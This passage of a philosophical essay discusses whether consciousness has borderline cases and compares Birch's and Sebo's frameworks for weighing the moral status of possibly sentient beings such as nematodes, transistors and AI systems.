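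3. So somewhere in the series, a tiny change switches experience on.

Nervous systems evolved by small changes, and each person's nervous system develops from a single cell, which supports premise 1. Panpsychists can reject the premise because they think even the simplest things have experience, and eliminativists can reject it because they think nothing does.

Premise 2 is stronger than the truism that everything is either conscious or not conscious. Some logicians accept that every man is either bald or not bald, but deny that the loss of any particular hair makes a man bald. The argument works only if consciousness is more like being exactly equal to 4, which has no borderline cases, than like baldness.

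In *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, Goff (2014) points out that if consciousness begins at a sharp line, a slight adjustment to one fundamental particle could decide whether a large object is conscious. He finds this deeply implausible.

### Why experience might have no borderline cases

Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares experience to a light, which may be bright or dim but is on if it glows at all. Experience can likewise be more or less intense, but he thinks that at any given moment a creature definitely has some or definitely has none.

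Tye (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism*, considers possible counterexamples to the view that sentience begins at a sharp line. A dental patient whose anaesthetic is taking effect may be unable to say whether she feels pain or only pressure, but she certainly feels something. Someone listening for very faint sounds may be unsure whether she heard one. Tye says if she didn't, she heard silence, which is also an experience. He cites an experiment in which people judged one long silence to be longer than two short silences that added up to the same length. Sounds produce the same illusion.

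This is good evidence that people can hear silence. But everyone in these examples is awake and has plenty of other experiences, so the examples don't show whether a much simpler creature could be a borderline case.

*Are Our Concepts Conscious State and Conscious Creature Vague?* (Antony, 2008) argues that our concept of consciousness is sharp because we can't conceive of a borderline case. We can picture a row of men, each with slightly less hair than the last, but we can't picture a similar row for consciousness. A point of view can't be what varies along the row, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. Brain structure can't be either, because our ordinary concept of consciousness leaves open whether consciousness is physical. Antony's earlier paper, *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), argues that if the concept is both sharp and correct, common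 theories that tie consciousness to complex physical or functional properties are false. However, the concept could be sharp but incorrect.

Simon's own argument is about language:

1. Whenever something is a borderline case, some description of it shows competent speakers why. For example, a height of 5 feet 10 inches can show why a man is borderline tall.
2. A purely physical description can't do this for consciousness. We can always conceive of a "zombie" that fits the description and has no experience at all.
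3. Other descriptions fail too, for instance because they merely assert that the case is borderline.
4. So consciousness has no borderline cases.

Line 1 is the weak point. It works for "tall" because the meaning of the word connects it with height. If zombies are conceivable, the meaning of "conscious" doesn't connect it with physical facts in this way, so we might be unable to recognise a borderline case even with a complete physical description of it.

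### The argument for borderline cases

In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) sets out four options: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, a sharp line separates what is conscious from what isn't, or some cases are borderline. He argues that anyone who thinks consciousness arises from ordinary biological or functional processes should choose the last.

Panpsychists can't easily avoid choosing between a sharp line and a blurred one. Even if single electrons are conscious, a panpsychist still has to say which combinations of particles are. If every combination is conscious, however scattered, then each particle in a person's body belongs to something like $10^{10^{79}}$ conscious systems. If only some combinations are conscious, the panpsychist still has to say whether the line between those and the rest is sharp or blurred.

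Schwitzgebel's main argument is that nearly every scientific theory bases consciousness on something that comes in degrees. If experience requires broadcasting information within the brain, how many systems must receive it? If it requires a certain kind of learning, how long must a memory last, and how flexible must the learning be? None of these theories gives a reason to draw the line at any exact point.

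Schwitzgebel finds no point in the animal kingdom or in fetal development where many properties change together, as they do when water freezes. Abilities appear gradually and at different times, which weakens the comparison a defender of a sharp line might make between freezing and the start of experience. People already have experiences in dreams, so waking up, though sudden, need not be when experience begins. If experience could switch on while almost nothing else changed, it would seem to have hardly any effect on thought or behaviour.

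A defender of a sharp line might say that experience begins with a tiny amount, just as having a penny is slightly but definitely different from having no money. Schwitzgebel asks which animal has that little experience. A lizard has complex vision, so if it sees consciously at all, it presumably sees more than a single grey dot. The same reasoning applies to ants and snails, and eventually to something as simple as a thermostat. This is a problem only for people who think thermostats are too simple to be conscious. Defenders of integrated information theory (IIT), for example, already accept that some very simple systems are conscious.

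Schwitzgebel (2021) recalls in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* that Tye once defended borderline cases of consciousness. Tye still agrees that every plausible physical basis for consciousness is vague. If consciousness were a brain rhythm of about 40 hertz, for example, there would be no reason to identify it with exactly 40 hertz rather than 40.0001. But he now thinks consciousness is sharp, so he concludes that it can't be identical to any such physical basis. He instead proposes "consciousness*", a sharp feature of the most basic particles that has no content of its own. On his view, it transfers to a brain state once that state is definitely part of a global workspace, which broadcasts information widely.

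Tye compares the transfer of consciousness* to a nightclub that admits only good-looking people. Someone who is borderline good-looking doesn't get in, so everyone is either inside or outside. The philosopher David Papineau, reviewing Tye's book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that the condition for the transfer is itself vague, so it would be arbitrary which borderline states received consciousness*. Requiring that a state "definitely" meet the condition doesn't help much, because it can be unclear which states definitely do. A doorman can settle such cases at a nightclub, but nothing in Tye's theory settles them.

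### Trying to imagine a borderline experience

Schwitzgebel used to find borderline consciousness baffling. He wrote in *One Reason I'm Worried About My Concept* (2009) that he could imagine a bottle that was neither clearly in a backpack nor clearly out of it, but couldn't understand how experience could be vague in the same way.

He now thinks the attempt to imagine what a borderline state is like is bound to fail, because we would have to imagine it feeling some definite way, and a state that definitely feels some way isn't borderline. Looking for borderline baldness through a filter that shows only definitely bald men would fail for the same reason. He also compares the demand that we imagine such a state to a student's complaint that imaginary numbers can't exist because nobody can count 3*i* sheep.

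Papineau also draws on Thomas Nagel's account of imagination, in which we imagine an experience from the inside by putting ourselves into a conscious state that resembles it. A state that resembled a borderline conscious one would itself be only borderline conscious, so we couldn't bring it clearly to mind.

We can also think about a borderline case of consciousness from the outside, as biologists think about viruses, which are arguably borderline alive. In the nineteenth century, many people would have said that a thing either has a vital force or lacks it. Tye replies that life has a functional definition and consciousness doesn't, so a new, vaguer concept would be a concept of something other than consciousness. Papineau thinks this assumes what Tye needs to prove. Our belief that consciousness has a sharp boundary might also come from a mistaken theory, one that treats consciousness as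 something extra and nonphysical.

We would probably be unable to imagine a borderline experience whether or not borderline cases exist, so failing to imagine one is only weak evidence that there are none. The argument for them rests on the graded basis of consciousness, and Schwitzgebel doesn't commit to any particular example. One possible example comes from experiments in which a second image masks a picture. People usually see the picture consciously if it lasts 200 milliseconds, and usually don't if it lasts 30. Between these durations they are often unsure, and some of their perceptions might be borderline conscious.

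### Gradualism and the dimensions of consciousness

In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, Godfrey-Smith (2021) argues that if experience is physical, it must have arisen gradually, so there were probably stages at which it was partly present. This doesn't mean that plants and bacteria are slightly conscious. He points out that saying height comes in degrees doesn't imply that many more people are tall. He uses "sentient" for any felt experience, with or without valence.

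Gradualism is also compatible with different views about when experience began. Lakhany (2025), in *Evolution & Experience*, defends the "latecomer" view, that experience arose late in evolution, against Godfrey-Smith's view that later abilities transformed older, simpler forms of experience. Godfrey-Smith notes that experience could have arisen gradually even if it arose late.

Godfrey-Smith's account of human experience makes it easier to understand how sentience could be partly present. A driver on a familiar road may be thinking about tomorrow's plans, but Godfrey-Smith thinks the road, the seat, hunger and mood still affect what it is like to be the driver, although they get little attention. If experience has many such aspects, they could have evolved separately and by degrees. This doesn't fully answer the comparison of sentience to a light that is either on or off, because we can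 still ask whether a creature with only the faintest trace of one aspect has any experience at all.

Godfrey-Smith also doubts that a single scale runs from less conscious to more conscious. *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), by the philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen, makes a similar case about human states. Someone having a vivid dream may have richer visual experiences than someone who is awake but heavily sedated, yet be less able to respond to the surroundings, so neither state is simply higher than the other. The paper proposes comparing such states along several dimensions, including which contents can enter experience and how far the person can use them in reasoning, memory and action.

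This is compatible with a sharp boundary of consciousness, just as a country can have an exact border even if its land varies in height, rainfall and soil. Schwitzgebel lists the three among those who reject borderline cases of consciousness.

### From a photodiode to a robot in small steps

Suppose an engineer starts with a one-way photodiode and adds a feedback connection, which gives it a brief memory. She then mounts it on wheels with a battery that light recharges, so it needs light. Bright light also overheats its circuits, so it must balance its need for light against its need to stay cool. Next, she enables it to learn which parts of the floor are bright or hot. Finally, she gives it a model of its own position, size and movement. She could make each of these additions gradually.

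| Addition | How to make it gradual | Who would see it as important |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Strengthen the feedback from zero | Defenders of IIT, because of the loop |
| A second need | Increase the influence of heat from zero | Solms |
| Learning | Raise the learning rate from zero | Ginsburg and Jablonka, if the learning becomes open-ended |
| A model of the body | Add one variable at a time | Merker, and Barron and Klein |

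Under IIT, the sharp line is the presence of a feedback loop, which must be physical and not just part of a program. Memory without feedback wouldn't be enough. If each unit in a two-unit loop copied the other correctly only 51% of the time, the effect of one on the other would score about 0.015 in IIT 4.0, which is far below the 1 for a perfect copy but still above zero. Tye objects that if any integrated information above zero is enough, thermometers are conscious, and if a larger amount is required, consciousness is vague.

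The other theories in the table don't set an exact threshold for each feature. Solms also requires the device to work out its own condition from uncertain signals. Key and Brown would deny feeling to any device in the series that didn't predict its own processing at two levels.

A tiny change to a learning program can abruptly change its behaviour. If the four-number program's learning rate is zero, it never learns to avoid the hot square. If the rate is one in a million, a single visit lowers its estimate for moving there from 0 to −0.00001. The estimate for staying is still 0, so a program that always takes the option with the higher estimate now stays on the cool square. It would be strange to conclude that feeling begins with so small a change.

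Tye would look for a global workspace, and none of these devices clearly has one. An engineer could add one gradually too. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel notes that an artificial system could make information available to some of its processes but not others. If the heat signal reached three of the robot's five processes, Schwitzgebel could count it as borderline conscious. Tye would say the signal isn't conscious unless it definitely meets his condition.

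Simon's position implies that each device either definitely has experience or definitely lacks it, but doesn't settle which. He says that a series of ever simpler systems, described in physical or functional terms, could not show us a borderline case. Antony would say that our present concept of consciousness allows only a yes or a no, though he accepts that we might adopt a more graded concept as science advances. Schwitzgebel would expect borderline cases somewhere between clearly unconscious and clearly conscious systems, but which devices, if any, are borderline depends on the correct theory of consciousness.

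Godfrey-Smith would not draw a single line, and he might deny that the series leads to experience at all. *Inferring Consciousness in Phylogenetically Distant Organisms* (Godfrey-Smith, 2024) ties felt experience partly to large-scale patterns of neural activity, which ordinary electronics may lack. *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025) discusses the danger of treating evolution as a ladder when it branches. The photodiode series is a ladder only because the engineer chose the order, and she could have added the body model before the learning.

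### Blurred sentience and sharp moral status

If sentience is necessary and sufficient for being a moral patient, then when there is no definite answer about whether a being is sentient, there is also none about whether it is a patient. Simon similarly says that whether fish, fetuses and people in vegetative states could have borderline moral status probably depends on whether they could be borderline conscious.

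People can still draw a sharp line for practical purposes. Many countries set the voting age at 18, although maturity comes gradually. We could decide to treat only definitely sentient beings as moral patients, but that rule wouldn't show that a being just below the line is owed nothing. Godfrey-Smith might see less of a problem here, since he thinks we decide where the boundary of moral concern lies.

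Moral status could have borderline cases even if experience begins at a sharp line. Tye and Simon deny that it can be indefinite whether a creature has any experience, but both accept that it can be indefinite whether an experience is a pain. An affective sentientist, who ties moral status to pleasant or unpleasant experience, could therefore agree with them about experience and still hold that some creatures are borderline moral patients, such as one whose only experience is somewhere between neutral and unpleasant.

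Closer To Truth's *Tye's Irreducible Consciousness* reports an objection from the philosophers Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget that even a borderline pain feels some fully determinate way. That may be right, but an exact feeling could be neither clearly neutral nor clearly unpleasant, just as an exact shade can be neither clearly red nor clearly orange.

How much a sharp line matters depends on how moral weight relates to sentience. If weight rises from zero along with sentience, a being just above the line has almost no weight, so it makes little practical difference whether the line is sharp. If all moral patients count equally, a sharp line means that a tiny change to a circuit could give something with no moral weight as much weight as a person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raised a similar problem using the example of an unconscious AI system that gains only a shrimp's sentience.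 Those who believe in a sharp line can avoid this result by holding that moral weight starts near zero.

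## How to treat beings that might be sentient

Farmers plough fields full of nematodes, and biologists give nematodes electric shocks. Both have to decide how to treat these animals before any theory of consciousness is proven, and the question of whether nematodes are sentient may have no definite answer. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo have each proposed a way to make such decisions. Birch starts from the evidence that a being might be sentient, and Sebo starts from the probability that it matters morally.

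### Birch's precautionary framework

Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, sorts beings into three groups:

- A being is a "sentience candidate" if evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore. The evidence must also be rich enough to show what might harm the being and to help people design precautions.
- A being is an "investigation priority" if it falls short of this, but more research could plausibly make it a candidate and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.
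- Everything else is neither.

Birch intends these categories to replace the question "Is it sentient?" because people have to act while they still disagree about the answer (*Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, 2025).

Birch argues that every reasonable ethical view includes a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering. Anyone whose decision could cause suffering in a being that might be sentient is therefore reckless or negligent if they don't at least consider precautions. For example, a cook who doubts that crabs feel anything must still consider precautions before boiling one alive.

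Precautions should be proportionate to the risk. Birch would have panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, judge this by asking whether a measure is permissible in principle, whether it reduces the risk enough, whether it goes further than necessary, and whether it fits with how society treats similar cases. He himself proposes stunning crabs electrically, killing them quickly by a mechanical method and only then boiling them.

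Birch counts adult insects as sentience candidates and nematodes as investigation priorities. He excludes single cells and disconnected spinal cords because every theory he considers well enough supported gives a crucial role to the forebrain, the midbrain or something that works like one of them. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *The edge of sentience in animals* (2024), he also excludes plants, for lack of credible evidence.

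A photodiode would fail the test for the same reason as a single cell. Birch does take one form of IIT seriously, but only an "empirical" form that ties consciousness to a region at the back of the cortex. He accepts speculation about much simpler systems in the seminar room, but not as a basis for policy. If the test were only that nobody can conclusively rule out sentience, he says, it would exclude nothing.

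Some fairly simple machines could still become candidates for sentience. The OpenWorm project is trying to reproduce the nematode's 302 neurons in software, and Birch warns that copies of animal brains might be sentient without being very intelligent.

### Sebo's one-in-a-thousand bar

Sebo (2024), in *The Edge of the Moral Circle*, compares Birch's framework with his own. Sebo holds that if a being has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering morally, we should give it some consideration in decisions that affect it. Drunk driving is wrong for a similar reason, since it puts people at risk even though most drunk drivers kill no one.

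Sebo's probability covers doubts about ethics as well as science. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to strong IIT, which applies everywhere in nature, and a 5% chance to the view that any experience makes something a moral patient. If the two are independent, a photodiode with a feedback loop has a 0.25% chance of being a moral patient, or one in 400, which meets Sebo's threshold. Someone who gives each claim only 1% gets one in 10,000, which is below the threshold, and nobody can show which of these people is right.

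A being that meets the threshold doesn't necessarily count as much as a person, and it may only warrant more research. Sebo argues that all vertebrates, many invertebrates and many future AI systems meet it. He leaves open whether plants, microbes and current AI systems do. In an interview with Sentientism, he said his own arguments had "surprisingly and distressingly" pushed him towards giving plants, fungi and microscopic organisms a little consideration. *Moral Circle Explosion* (Sebo, 2022) had already argued for extending some consideration to quintillions of beings.

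| | Birch | Sebo |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Evidence of a realistic possibility of sentience | At least a 0.1% chance of mattering morally |
| Nematodes | Investigation priority | Clear the bar if their chance is that high |
| Plants and single cells | Neither | Open |
| Photodiode with a loop | Neither, if we apply his test | Depends on the probabilities |
| What follows | Proportionate precautions for candidates, research for priorities | Some consideration, which may mean precautions or research |

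The two approaches differ partly because Birch is advising governments about the near future. Sebo says he too would set plants and microbes aside if he were discussing today's animal welfare laws. But they also differ on how to handle disagreement. Birch wants rules that people with any reasonable view can accept as fair. Sebo cites John Adenitire's objection that this gives reasonable defenders of the status quo a veto over reform. Sebo's probability threshold avoids giving anyone a veto, but it requires probability estimates that people can trust.

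### Published probabilities

Muehlhauser published his own probabilities of consciousness in 2017. In 2019, Waldhorn, Davis and two colleagues at Rethink Priorities gave their personal opinions after a long project on invertebrates. The organisation later produced a figure for nematodes, and the Digital Consciousness Model of 2026 includes one for the chatbot ELIZA.

| Being | Estimate | Where it comes from |
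|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 10% | Muehlhauser's intuition |
| Gazami crab | 7% | Muehlhauser's intuition |
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | Under 5% | Muehlhauser's intuition |
| *C. elegans* | "Probably no" | Waldhorn's review of the evidence |
| *C. elegans* | 6.8% | Rethink Priorities' later calculation |
| Plants, bacteria and other single-celled organisms | "Approximately zero" | Davis's opinion |
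| ELIZA | 0.6% | The Digital Consciousness Model |

Muehlhauser chose his numbers first and then identified four factors that had influenced him: how distantly an animal is related to humans, how similar its brain is to a human brain, how sophisticated its behaviour is, and how much processing power it has. He gave higher figures (25% for fruit flies and 20% for crabs) for "consciousness of a sort I intuitively morally care about", which he suspects is a slightly broader category. He has no evidence that his judgments are well calibrated (that statements he gives a 70% chance, for example, turn out true about 70% of the time). He is "genuinely unsure" whether anyone should act on them.

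*Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* describes a more elaborate method, in which Rethink Priorities ran Monte Carlo simulations for eighteen organisms, repeating a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. But the 6.8% probability of sentience for *C. elegans* came largely from one researcher's off-the-cuff decision to treat "probably not sentient" as a probability of 10% to 35%. The other people consulted had said under 1% or under 2%, and evidence about the worm hardly changed the result. The researcher now thinks the figure should be lower.

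Davis said that when he estimated the chance that plants or single cells are sentient, he was really estimating the chance that nearly everything he understands about sentience is wrong. He couldn't tell whether this was one in ten thousand, one in a million or one in a hundred billion, a range that spans a factor of ten million. There is no obvious reason to think anyone could estimate the chance more precisely for a photodiode.

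Jason Schukraft, another member of the team, opposed publishing any numbers because he expected readers to copy them into spreadsheets and leave out the caveats. For example, without the caveats, ELIZA's 0.6% would put that 1960s chatbot above Sebo's bar if consciousness is enough for moral status.

### More nematodes than people

Johan van den Hoogen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the top 15 centimetres of the world's soil contain about 4.4 × 10²⁰ nematodes, or some 55 billion for every person alive. We can compare their interests with ours by multiplying their number by the probability that they are sentient and by their moral weight if they are. With a probability of 1% and a weight in proportion to neurons, so that 285 million nematodes equal one human, the result is

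$$4.4 \times 10^{20} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{285{,}000{,}000} \approx 15 \text{ billion}$$

So nematodes would matter as much as 15 billion people, nearly twice the current human population. The next table gives the total as a multiple of all human interests, for three probabilities and three ways of setting the weight.

| Nematodes that equal one human | 6.8% probability | 1% | 0.1% |
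|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 (square root of neuron count) | 220,000 | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| 285 million (in proportion to neurons) | 13 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 80 quadrillion (square of neuron count) | Under 0.0000001 | Under 0.0000001 | Under 0.0000001 |

If moral weight is proportional to neuron count, nematodes together outweigh humanity once their probability of sentience exceeds about 0.5%. But the choice of weighting affects the result far more than the probability does. Because neuron counts are a poor guide to moral weight, nobody has a good reason to choose one weighting over another.

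A large total isn't enough to decide what to do, either. A kind of farming that reduces the number of nematodes might be an enormous benefit if their lives contain more suffering than pleasure, or a catastrophe if their lives are good. Some people have nevertheless used this reasoning to judge foods, and even charities for humans, mainly by their effects on soil animals.

Researchers at Rethink Priorities object that they did not design their method for animals so unlikely to be sentient. That warning is fair, but they estimated an 8.2% chance that silkworms are sentient, only slightly higher than their estimate for nematodes, so a critic can reasonably ask where the method stops applying.

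### If every transistor has a chance

Transistors, the tiny switches in computer chips, are even more numerous than nematodes, though they have no nervous systems. The Computer History Museum estimated in 2018 that manufacturers had made 13 sextillion (1.3 × 10²²) of them. Suppose each has a one-in-a-million chance of being a moral patient and, if it is one, a millionth of a person's moral weight. Together they would then matter as much as 13 billion people. If the probability were one in a billion, they would still matter as much as 13 million people.

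IIT gives some reason to assign parts of a chip a nonzero probability of sentience. A common type of computer memory stores each bit in two NOT gates that feed each other, much like the two-unit loop that has experience according to IIT.

However small the probability and the weight are, a large enough number of devices will outweigh humanity. In a similar problem, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but if the promised reward is large enough, multiplying it by its tiny probability seems to show that you should hand over the wallet.

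### Ignoring tiny probabilities

One solution is to treat probabilities of sentience below some cutoff as zero. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues point out in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* that nearly everyone opposes taking excessive risks of causing gratuitous suffering, but the practical implications depend on which risks are excessive. Sebo doesn't settle whether a one-in-a-million chance deserves any consideration.

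A cutoff at a one in a thousand chance of sentience would exclude the transistors in the example, but not nematodes with a 1% chance. It wouldn't exclude insects either, since Rethink Priorities' *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* puts the chances for small invertebrates such as shrimp and insects closer to one in ten.

Ignoring small risks can also be plainly wrong. If a factory exposes each of a million people to a one-in-10,000 risk of death, we should expect about 100 of them to die. Transistors are different because probably either all of them are sentient or none are. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of being sentient, by far the most likely outcome is that none are, so it is more reasonable to ignore the risk to transistors than the risk from the factory.

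But any exact cutoff is arbitrary, and its placement can greatly change the result. With weights proportional to neurons, raising the probability that nematodes are sentient from 0.09% to 0.11% would take their total moral weight from zero to about a fifth of humanity's. The published estimates are far too rough to distinguish those two probabilities.

### Demanding evidence about the candidate

Birch avoids the multiplication by requiring positive evidence about the particular being. The case for sentience in a transistor or a photodiode rests almost entirely on a general theory, so neither would qualify, however many there are.

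Muehlhauser imagined programming a character in a simple video game to plan its route, then giving it damage sensors, a health counter and a "brain" that receives the sensors' signals. None of these additions made him think the character was a moral patient. He began to worry only when he imagined a program too complicated for him to follow, or one that seemed to capture the details of his own experience. These are only his intuitions, but they illustrate how concern can depend on what a particular system does.

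One objection is that a lack of evidence may only show that nobody has looked. Birch accepts this about AI, writing in December 2023 that the main reason large language models were not sentience candidates was that researchers lacked good tests, not that anyone could be sure the models felt nothing. For beings that researchers haven't studied enough, he recommends urgently gathering evidence instead of guessing which precautions might help. This is sensible, since a precaution based on a guess could make things worse.

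Requiring evidence of sentience still leaves the problem of how many insects there are, because insects meet that requirement. Birch cites an estimate that 100 trillion insects live on insecticide-treated land in the United States at any one time. If they were all like fruit flies, to which Muehlhauser gives a 25% chance, and were weighted by their number of neurons, together they would matter as much as about 48 million people. Birch would let citizens' panels decide what response is proportionate. He accepts that a panel might sometimes choose to do nothing, for example if dust mites became candidates for sentience and no measure to help them passed the tests for proportionality.

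### Capping the weight of simple beings

We could instead cap how much simple beings count in total. For example, we might decide that all nematodes together can never matter more than 1% as much as humanity. Giving each nematode a very small weight wouldn't be enough, because a large enough population could still outweigh humanity.

But once nematodes reached the cap, hurting another trillion of them would make no moral difference. If a nematode can suffer, it is hard to see why its suffering should stop mattering because many others are suffering too. Bostrom's argument that identical experiences count separately also supports this objection. A cap also needs a list of the beings it covers, and someone could dismiss insects or chickens by adding them to it.

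A cap is easier to defend as a limit on how far we trust the calculation. Someone might spend at most 1% of a charity's budget on nematodes because the estimates are poor, without claiming that nematodes' suffering has a maximum value. That person should be willing to raise the cap if the evidence improves.

### Accepting the result

The last option is to accept that the smallest beings may matter more in total than humans do. Sebo rejects the idea that humans always take priority, but he thinks we may have a right to prioritise humanity for now, while we work to increase our ability to help others.

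For nematodes, accepting the result would mainly give us reason to research whether they feel anything, whether their lives are good or bad, and how farming affects them. Even a small chance of finding out could justify some spending, because the stakes could be so large.

It is hard to say what the research would look for in transistors. We have no more reason to think a transistor is better off switched on than off, so the opposite of any action that might help it seems just as likely to help. The total moral weight of all transistors could be enormous, but the expected benefit of any particular choice would still be about zero.

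### Asking about valence instead

The philosopher Tom McClelland (2026) argues in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* that research is unlikely to settle which machines are conscious. He suggests asking instead whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. A system with no such states can't be sentient, whether or not it is conscious. Similarly, we can conclude that sharks don't experience colour because they lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, even if we don't know whether they experience anything.

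An affective sentientist can therefore exclude the photodiode, which has no affective states, without deciding whether IIT is true. The proposal is less useful to people who think any experience is enough for moral status. McClelland assumes for the sake of argument that they are wrong.

The proposal is less useful when a system does have valenced states. Protecting all such systems could waste a great deal on machines that feel nothing, but limiting protection to those likely to be conscious requires judging which ones are, a question McClelland wanted to avoid. He therefore recommends not building AI systems with valenced states.

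How much the rule would forbid depends on what counts as valence. If a signal with a sign and a strength is enough, the rule would forbid the four-number program and much of the reinforcement learning that AI companies rely on. If a valenced state must also work like a mood and motivate the system to change that state, the rule would forbid far less. McClelland says critics must show that progress in AI requires valenced states, which would be easy under the loose definition and much harder under the strict one. He expects research to reduce the uncertainty about valence, but researchers still have to agree on a definition.

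Nematodes already exist, so we can't avoid the problem by not creating them. McClelland's question could still guide research on them. If their trade-offs and lasting response to shocks turned out to involve nothing like valence, an affective sentientist could stop worrying about nematodes even without a theory of consciousness.

### The costs of being wrong

Birch describes what can happen when people wrongly assume that someone feels nothing. Kate Bainbridge was 26 when an inflammation of her brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for about five months. Her carers presumed she was unconscious and didn't explain her treatment to her. After she recovered enough to use a keyboard, she described how frightening it had been when they suctioned her airway, and how she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain.

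Her case is a strong reason for caution about people with brain injuries, because we know human brains can produce pain, but a much weaker reason for caution about nematodes. Still, if nematodes do suffer, the number affected is vast, and they will never be able to tell us.

Wrongly assuming that something is sentient can also do harm, because money and effort spent on it could have helped beings that certainly suffer. Birch worries that mistaken campaigns for AI systems could draw attention away from animals, and that people might neglect one another for artificial companions that feel nothing.

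The harm a precaution would do matters as much as the probability that it will help. A laboratory loses almost nothing by shocking nematodes no more often or strongly than an experiment requires, even if they feel nothing. Banning research on them would sacrifice medical knowledge for an uncertain benefit. Photodiodes are in many devices that people depend on, including the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures the oxygen in a patient's blood. Removing the clip to protect the photodiode would endanger someone who can certainly suffer, and nobody could tell whether it helped the photodiode.
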